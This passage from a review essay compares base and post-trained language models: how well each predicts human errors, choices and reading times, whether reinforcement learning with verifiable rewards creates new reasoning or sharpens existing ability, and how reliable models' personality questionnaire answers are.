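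Written-out reasoning accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Because 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers included such reasoning, Hagendorff and colleagues tested its effect by telling the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. Both models complied, and ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, while the share of its answers that were tempting but wrong rose from 0% to 10%.

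The same reasoning helped the older model more. Prompting davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting answers from 80% to 29%. But its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because it often set up or solved the problem badly.

Practice with similar questions could explain more of the change. After seven solved examples, davinci-003's accuracy on questions like the one about the bats rose from 12% to 92%. Its accuracy on questions about prices rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples. If ChatGPT's training included many such questions, it could have learned to answer them without writing anything out. Hagendorff and colleagues consider this less likely for the semantic illusions, because the illusions have little in common. Still, ten solved illusions raised davinci-003's accuracy on the others from 18% to over 64%, so a model can learn to look for false assumptions in general.

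### Predicting what people choose

A model that makes fewer errors may be either more or less like people. ChatGPT-4 never gave the tempting wrong answer to the reflection questions, while people gave it 55% of the time. Davinci-003 gave it more often than people did, but its rate was still closer to theirs than ChatGPT-4's was.

Binz and colleagues measured this similarity on a much larger scale with a new dataset, Psych-201. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's entire session, including the instructions, everything they saw and every answer they gave.

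In one experiment, people press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. One participant saw "descentmajor", "bunkpunk", "seaplane", "bloodshed" and "westscheme", and got everything right except "seaplane", which they rejected. To predict this person well, a model has to allow for the mistake. Its score is the negative log-likelihood of the person's responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

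$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i \mid \text{transcript before response } i)$$

A lower score is better. Suppose one model always gives the correct key a probability of 95%. It scores 0.05 on each of the four words the person got right and 3.00 on "seaplane", for an average of 0.64. A model that always gives the correct key a probability of 80% scores 0.22 on each of the four and 1.61 on "seaplane", for an average of 0.50. The less confident model predicts this person better, even though both models favor the same keys.

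Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted human behavior better in almost every comparison. Measured by Cohen's $d$, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores, the base models' average advantage was 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models trained to process images.

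All three average effects are very small, below the $d$ of 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a random base-model score would be higher than a random chat-model score about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The result is convincing because it recurs across model families and sizes, but switching to a base model may make little difference in any single experiment.

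The instruction-tuned models did even worse with their own chat templates than with the plain text used in the main test, so a prompt format that might favor base models doesn't explain the loss.

Another possible explanation is that post-trained models are overconfident, like the 95% model in the example. Overconfidence alone would raise the negative log-likelihood without changing which response a model gives the highest probability. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often the model's top choice matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so overconfidence can't be the only cause, though it may account for part of the loss.

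The gap has grown in newer Qwen models. For instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the wider gap doesn't mean that newer chat models predict people worse than older ones. The Qwen2.5 gap may be too small, because that base model may already have picked up some behavior from chat models.

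Training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, the model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, predicted people better than its base model on tasks that were not in its training data. The average gain was 0.28 with a standard error of 0.10, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Part of the gain may come from Centaur's familiarity with this kind of transcript, but the result is still good evidence that the loss of human-like errors depends on what post-training rewards. Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality and education, had almost no effect, changing the fit by between -0.02 and 0.02.

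### How a stronger bias can mean a worse prediction

These results are compatible with the finding that instruction tuning strengthens some human biases, such as the certainty effect. A bias score measures only the shift between two prompts, not how well a model's probabilities match people's choices on either one, so a model can shift in the same direction as people and still predict their choices badly.

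Take the choice between a larger, riskier prize and $3,000, and suppose that people and two models choose the $3,000 option this often:

| | When it is a gamble | When it is guaranteed | Bias score | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 60% | 0.25 | |
| Base model | 45% | 55% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Chat model | 5% | 95% | 0.90 | 1.16 |

The chat model shows the classic certainty effect, but much more strongly than people do. The base model barely shows it, yet predicts people's choices far better. It scores 0.67, where lower is better and the best possible score, from matching people's percentages exactly, is 0.66. Giving each option a 50% chance would score 0.69, which is still much better than the chat model's score.

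In this invented case, both models favor the option that most people choose, so the chat model predicts people less well only because it is overconfident. Post-training has strengthened a human error here, but it can also make a model a worse predictor of people by removing one. If most people say that the cave is half full of bats on day 30, a model that is certain of the correct answer, day 59, will predict their answers badly.

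Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training on correct answers then overwrites them. They offer this as an explanation for the reasoning experiments, which, along with the language experiments, showed the largest losses. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the training.

### Games with and without a history

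Studies of people playing games show where the advantage of base models reverses. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and chat models on 10,050 decisions that people made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other player accepts or rejects the offer. In the other games, people haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate.

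At each decision, the researchers used a logit readout to get the model's probability that the person would accept. They then correlated these probabilities with what people did, and counted which model in each pair had the higher correlation:

| Setting | Base model wins | Chat model wins |
|---|---|---|
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
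| Games with a single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The 213 wins aren't independent evidence, because all the models predicted the same decisions and 97 of the 235 comparisons involved Qwen models. But the base models' advantage appeared across model families. It also held when both models in a comparison received plain text, and when both received the chat template.

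Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart conclude that post-training makes models predict how people should behave instead of how they do behave. In a single-round game, how people should behave and how they do behave are often similar. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The chat models' predictions were also closer to this equilibrium than the base models' were, with average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favors, which the single-round equilibrium doesn't capture.

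Another possible explanation is that, from the second round on, the prompt usually shows the player's earlier choices. A base model may continue that pattern and predict another rejection from a stubborn player, while a chat model may be more inclined to give its own view of the offer. In the first round and in the lotteries, the model has no earlier choices to learn from.

This would also explain the conflicting results on gambles. Psych-201 includes many experiments with risky choices, and Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain, but chat models predicted the lottery choices here better than base models did. Each Psych-201 transcript includes the participant's earlier answers, while each lottery prompt contained only one problem. The model had to predict what share of about 30 people chose each option in that problem.

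Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by replacing a player's earlier choices with those of another player who had received similar offers. The base models' advantage should mostly disappear if it comes from picking up an individual's habits, and mostly remain if it comes from expecting people to bluff and retaliate.

By contrast, the earlier *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) reported that larger models and those trained with RLHF behaved more like people. Both results can be right, because a model's own behavior in an experiment differs from its prediction of a particular person's next choice.

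### Survey wording and typos

People answer survey questions differently depending on the wording. For example, they tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for five such biases, using questions from a long-running American opinion survey. One original question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The altered version began "Wouldn't you agree" and offered only yes or no.

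They also made changes that people are known to ignore, such as typos and swapped letters. A human-like model should respond to the leading question and ignore the typos. No model did this consistently. The Llama 2 70B base model came closest, but it still reacted to typos or scrambled letters in the questions for three of the five biases.

The Llama 2 chat models generally reacted less than their base models to wording that biases people, especially leading questions. They reacted more to the harmless changes. In 23 of the 29 cases where both versions showed a significant effect, the effect was larger in the chat model. Model size had no consistent effect.

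One bias was an exception to this pattern. When a survey removes the middle option from a scale, people move to the mildly positive or negative answers. Nearly all the models trained with RLHF showed this shift more strongly than the Llama 2 base models did. Post-training therefore weakened some human-like biases and strengthened another within the same set of survey questions.

Refusals may also affect the chat models' results. Tjuatja and colleagues repeated each question until the model gave a valid answer. Since the smallest Llama 2 chat model often refuses survey questions, some of its answers may come from the few attempts when it didn't refuse.

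### Reading times

Reading offers a test of human-likeness that doesn't involve right answers. People slow down at words they don't expect. A model's version of this is surprisal, the negative log of the probability it gave to the word:

$$S(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

To test a model, researchers predict reading times from simple features such as word length, then add the model's surprisal and see how much the prediction improves. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) applied this test to 17 base models with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people reading stories and ten reading newspaper editorials. In all three model families, the smallest model gave the best fit and each larger one did worse, even though the larger models were better at predicting the next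 word.

The larger models predicted names too well to match human readers, who may pause at an unfamiliar surname that a large model has seen thousands of times. Oh (2023) found in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* that most models fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens and then became less human-like. The amount of text therefore seems to matter more than the number of parameters. People may also rely on simpler patterns than large models do. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) finds that models whose predictions resemble simple counts of short word sequences fit reading times best.

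The effect of size isn't universal, however. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on three kinds of text. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time. The numbers can be compared only within a row, because the datasets differ in size:

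| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1216 | 2219 | 2506 | 2610 | 2642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models predicted readers of the novel better and readers of the encyclopedia-style passages worse, so a study that used only one of these texts could have found either effect of size, depending on the text.

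Large models may also make internal predictions that are more human-like than their output. Researchers can convert the activations at an inner layer into next-word probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) found that the inner layers of large models fit human data as well as small models did, or better. On the story corpus that Oh and Schuler used, surprisal from the early layers improved the fit about three times as much as surprisal from the last layers. So additional training may keep the human-like predictions in earlier layers and add more accurate ones in later layers.

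The effect of post-training on how well models predict human reading times is less clear than later papers suggest. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) makes 34 comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models, using surprisal and two related measures. By a count from its table, the tuned model did worse in 19 comparisons and better in 15. With surprisal alone, the tuned Llama 2 and Falcon models did better in eight of ten. Binz and colleagues cite the study as showing that base models predict reading times better than tuned ones.

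The stronger result comes from adjusting for how well each model predicts ordinary text. Instruction tuning usually made the models worse at this. Among base models, worse predictors tend to fit readers better, so the tuned models should have improved more than they did. In 32 of the 34 comparisons, the tuned model fit readers less well than would be expected of a base model that predicts text equally well.

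RLHF can make models more human-like on language tasks other than reading. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024) tested three versions of GPT-3 on grammar and on knowledge of everyday events. The version trained with RLHF gave the most human-like answers, including the most human-like errors. Practice at answering questions may help chat models on tasks like these, but not when researchers only measure the surprisal of each word.

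Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin suspect that RLHF may particularly harm predictions of reading times, because the Falcon models, which had only supervised tuning, tended to improve. But a GPT-3.5 model with only supervised tuning predicted reading times worse than the GPT-3 base model on both sets of texts.

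## Whether reasoning appears only after fine-tuning

Reasoning models solve problems that their base models usually get wrong. Post-training may have taught them to reason, or it may only have made them use an ability the base models already had. A single test rarely shows which explanation is right, because a base model can fail for other reasons, such as continuing a question instead of answering it.

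*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu et al., 2023) proposes that in-context learning accounts for many of the abilities that seem to emerge in large models. In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, for instance from a few solved examples, and the paper proposes that instruction tuning makes it easier to trigger. Lu and colleagues used base and instruction-tuned models of several sizes as controls. They argue that a model that succeeds only after tuning, or only with solved examples, hasn't shown a separate ability to reason.

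### False beliefs

Another early comparison concerned theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe and want. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own basket. The correct answer is that Sally will look for the ball in her box, because she doesn't know that Anne moved it. In a second-order version, the question is what one character believes about another character's belief.

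In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) gave these tests to four base models, seven instruction-tuned models and 37 children aged 7 or 8. They added stories with white lies and sarcasm, and a test of nested beliefs that 36 older children also took. No base model reached the children's average score across all the tests, but several large instruction-tuned models did. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards cooperative communication, which requires attention to the other person's perspective.

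The false-belief results alone don't fit so well with the idea that reasoning appears only after fine-tuning. Three of the four base models beat the children on the first-order test. On the second-order test, most base and chat models fell to the children's level or below. Falcon 7B gives the clearest comparison between a base model and its own chat version, and the chat version did worse, failing every second-order question.

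The comparison with children is also shaky. A correct location earned one point and a good explanation earned two. The researchers gave the base models the correct location before asking for an explanation, while the children had to explain their own answers. So a base model could get the location wrong and still score 0.67 out of 1, which is higher than the children's average of 0.45 on the first-order test. The base models also completed sentences instead of answering questions. Van Duijn and colleagues think this kind of difference explains why GPT-3 did badly in their study but well in an earlier one that used sentence completion.

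These models date from spring 2023 or earlier, and the study provides little evidence about whether tuning creates theory of mind. A better test would give newly written stories to every checkpoint of one model lineage, in both formats.

### Giving a model many attempts

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison because a program can check the answers, so researchers can let a model try the same problem hundreds of times. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

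$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice $p$ is unknown. Researchers generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random group of $k$ attempts would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten attempts at a problem are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

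A model can lead at $k = 1$ and trail at large $k$. Take an invented benchmark with two problems:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 58% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost problem B.

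*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B to versions of the same models trained with RLVR. For mathematics, RLVR started directly from the base model, so SFT couldn't affect the result. The RLVR models did much better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

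In a further experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same source, Omni-MATH, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
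| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain at pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at pass@256 came later. Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently surpass trained ones at large $k$, but the results in this table are less clear-cut. They also trained a model with each of six algorithms, and all six models beat the base model at pass@256 on MATH-500. Three also beat it on the Omni-MATH test problems, though by no more than 0.6 points.

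They conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition, the 7B base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. They also report that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, but they checked this on only two problems.

With so many attempts, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. In one of the solutions they print, the model has to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain things. It first gets a negative number, notes that this is impossible and tries again, eventually reaching the correct answer of 73. The method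 in that last attempt is sound, but the model adds up the possessions to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the answer is right only because the two errors cancel.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Reweighting alone wouldn't produce the loss at large $k$ that Yue and colleagues found, although their result is often taken to mean that RLVR only reweights what the base model already does. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the formula for ideal preference training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem. Pass@k should then rise at every $k$, except on problems that the base model always or never solves, where it should stay the same. A fall in pass@256 means that real training lowered the odds of a correct answer on some problems, perhaps because updates that helped on one problem hurt on another. Yue and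 colleagues had left out the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, but adding a small one lowered pass@128 further.

*ProRL* (2025) argues that longer reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss at pass@k. Longer training can't be enough on its own to expand the set of solvable problems, because more steps shrank that set in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

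A total can also hide gains and losses on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, both on a separate benchmark and among problems like those in the training set, while others stopped being solvable. When RLVR used only problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

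This is the best evidence so far that RLVR can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but the paper goes too far in saying that the base model can't solve them. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Given another 256 attempts, the same base model would solve about 23% of such problems. Researchers therefore need to retest the base model and compare its gains with the trained model's.

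*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model could solve new problems without learning any new skill. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole chain with probability

$$0.70^{20} \approx 0.0008$$

and has only an 18% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time on a single attempt. Each step was already within the base model's ability, but the problem as a whole was almost out of reach. In a case like this, people who say that training taught the model to reason and people who say that it sharpened an existing ability may agree on all the facts.

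*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a training method meant to preserve the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary RLVR came from preserving that ability. The paper covers one model family and two benchmarks, but most of these studies would be better if they followed its suggestion to report how many problems a model loses the ability to solve, as well as its final score.

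### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

The belief that reinforcement learning creates reasoning comes largely from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek made this model by applying reinforcement learning to its V3 base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the model's answers grew longer and more accurate during training, and that its developers reported an "aha moment", when it began to reconsider what it had written, often with a word such as "wait".

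In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the V3 base model for self-reflection on 500 MATH questions. They found a fair number of instances, including "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often, so training changed the behavior. But R1-Zero's reflections didn't necessarily come with higher accuracy, so the word "wait" is a poor measure of reasoning.

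The growth in length is also weaker evidence than it seems. DeepSeek used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. The original version divides each answer's effect by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a 100-token one, which encourages long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a second source of bias, wrong answers became much shorter.

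The prompt template can distort the measured gain even more. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model specialized in mathematics, with different templates. Given suitable training questions, each version reached an average of about 40% over five benchmarks, but they started from very different scores:

| Template | Before training | After training (approximate) | Apparent gain |
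|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 7.9% | 40% | 32 points |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 40% | 16 points |
| No template | 33.1% | 40% | 7 points |

Someone who tested the model only with the R1 template would attribute a 32-point gain to reinforcement learning, but removing the template is enough to gain 25 of those points. The 7B version scored 0.0% with the R1 template and 38.2% with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would mean the models had already received something like supervised fine-tuning.

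### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

The base model also affects how much reinforcement learning can add. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at 30%.

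The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four before fine-tuning, and much more often than Llama did. Llama 3.1 70B showed them more often than the 3B Llama model, but it still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by fine-tuning Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to show these habits, then repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen's original result, and it did just as well when all the solutions in the examples were wrong. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at about 30 to 35%. So the benefit came from the habits, not from correct answers or extra length.

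They also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text selected for these habits, and the model again improved as Qwen had. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they gave Llama 3.2 3B more mathematical text before reinforcement learning. Each experiment varies the training text but starts from the same model weights, so these results are much better evidence about pretraining than a comparison between Qwen and Llama.

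These results also make it harder to say that reasoning comes from one stage of training. Llama picked up the habits from pretraining text in one experiment and from fine-tuning examples in another, and both times reinforcement learning then built on them to raise its score. However, the fine-tuning examples came from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$ they tested, which suggests that imitating a stronger model can add reasoning ability that their RLVR runs did not.

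### Rewards that carry no information

The strangest evidence comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using rewards that ranged from accurate to useless. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
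| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding a model by coin flip can't teach it mathematics, so most of this improvement must have drawn on something the model already had. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when rewarded the same way. OLMo 2 7B made significant gains only with correct rewards.

Random rewards change the model in a consistent direction, which is puzzling because their effects should cancel out. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set percentage. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 5% reaches its limit at 6%, but one with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore restricts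 increases for unlikely tokens but not for very likely ones, so training shifts the model toward outputs it was already likely to produce.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 65% of its solutions as Python code before training and more than 90% afterward, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, even using code every time would have raised the score only from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

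The template may account for much of the rest. Liu and colleagues measured the same base model at 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's template and 69.0% without a template. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards. The two studies didn't use identical settings, but random-reward training may have done little more than reverse the drop in accuracy caused by the template.

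### Problems the model had already seen

A high score without a template could itself come from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination, meaning that benchmark problems had leaked into the training text. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
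|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from those incomplete versions, which is very strong evidence that it had seen many of the problems before. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on the newer AIME 2025 problems, no reward other than the one for correct answers added more than 4.5 points.

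Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorized. Correct rewards raised accuracy steadily, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the gains from useless rewards come from contamination rather than mathematical skill. The arithmetic test can't fully support this, because its problems require long exact calculations, and a habit of setting up solutions in code would help much less with those than with competition problems, even if the model had memorized nothing.

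The explanation is still disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that useless rewards switch Qwen to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, calls the question open. It cites work in which the clipping effect was too small to matter and some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

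Random rewards can also affect models from the same family differently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on identical answers with random rewards, and one changed much more than the other. Strings of random tokens also had very different effects depending on whether an instruction to solve a math problem came before them. OLMo 2 is a good choice for such work because researchers can search its public training text for the test problems.

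A test of a new training method needs a control from the same model family. For Qwen, that control can be a Qwen model trained with rewards assigned by coin flip, which shows how much Qwen gains from a useless reward, much as a placebo group does in a drug trial. An untrained Llama model can't show this. Compared with the coin-flip control, rewarding correct answers accounted for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points Qwen gained on MATH-500.

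### What would settle the dispute

Most of this evidence comes from fairly short training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues claim that RLVR triggers existing abilities, but they limit this claim to the amounts of computation that open projects use. Much longer training could give a different result.

A more decisive experiment would start from a base model with public training text, such as Olmo 3 before midtraining, and use problems written after that text was collected. Researchers would first find the prompt format that works best for the base model, then train several copies of it with correct rewards and several with random ones. They would give every model, including the base model, a fresh set of attempts at each problem.

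The researchers would take the problems that only the correctly rewarded models solve and break the solutions into steps. They would then give the base model all the earlier steps and ask for the next one. If the base model can usually produce each step, training made it reliable enough to complete the whole solution. If the base model fails at some step even after thousands of attempts, and the trained model gets that step right, then reinforcement learning taught the model something it couldn't do before.

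## Where personality, opinions and self-reports come from

A personality questionnaire has no answer key, so researchers judge whether a model's answer to an item like "I am the life of the party" means anything by checking whether it agrees with the model's other answers, its behavior or its activations. Chat models pass more of these checks than base models. This may be because post-training gives a model its character, or because a base model can continue a text by anyone and so doesn't answer as any one person.

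### Personality questionnaires

Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44. Each model rated how well each statement described it, usually from 1 to 5, and the researchers used its logits to find its most likely rating.

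They first checked whether the scores were reliable, meaning that items about the same trait give consistent results. Someone who agrees with "I am the life of the party" should tend to agree with an item about being talkative and disagree with one about being quiet. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items, after flipping the ratings of items like the one about being quiet, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

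where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the ratings for item $i$ across respondents and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their total scores. For two items with equal variances and a correlation of $r$, this becomes $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.8 gives an alpha of 0.89, and a correlation of -0.2 gives -0.5.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing, so the researchers also checked validity. Extraversion scores on the long questionnaire should correlate with extraversion scores on the short one (convergent validity), and more strongly than with agreeableness scores (discriminant validity). They should also correlate with whatever extraversion correlates with in people, such as positive emotions (criterion validity).

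These checks need many respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues created 1,250 from each model by combining 50 short self-descriptions with different wordings of the instructions and answer options. One description is of someone who blogs about saltwater aquariums and is allergic to peanuts. These are the average correlations between the two questionnaires:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
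| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | -0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | -0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

Alpha ranged from -0.55 to 0.67 for the PaLM base model and averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for its tuned version. A model can get a negative alpha by giving similar ratings to "talkative" and "quiet". Larger size helped only after tuning, as the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.90 between the 8B and 540B tuned PaLM models but stayed at zero for the Llama 2 base models from 7B to 70B.

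Since all 1,250 respondents are the same model with different prompts, a high correlation means the model plays the aquarium owner much the same way on both questionnaires. This is good evidence that it can stay in character, but much weaker evidence that it has a personality of its own.

The test was also unusually hard for base models. Each item came in a separate prompt that began with an instruction to match the description. Owning an aquarium reveals little about extraversion, so a base model could continue as a talkative owner on one item and a shy owner on the next. The correlation would then be near zero even if both owners had coherent personalities.

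In a later experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues stated the trait outright in the prompts, with phrases like "extremely talkative". They left out the base models because those models' first results were so unreliable. But a base model can take on a trait when the prompt makes the trait clear, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed with the malicious and kind versions of Alex.

### Self-reports and behavior

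Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave questionnaires to six base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and to their chat versions. They collected 27 answers to each item by varying the system prompt and the randomness of the sampling, and by repeating runs. The chat models' answers varied less than the base models' on self-regulation and on every Big Five trait except agreeableness. The size of the reduction is unclear because the text gives 40% to 45% and a figure caption gives 60% to 66%.

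The chat models also described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. In a regression that predicts whether scores came from a base or a chat model, openness had a coefficient of 1.48, which means that one extra standard deviation of openness multiplies the odds that the scores came from a chat model by $e^{1.48}$, or about 4.4. Han and colleagues misread this coefficient as the difference in openness when they say that chat models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher.

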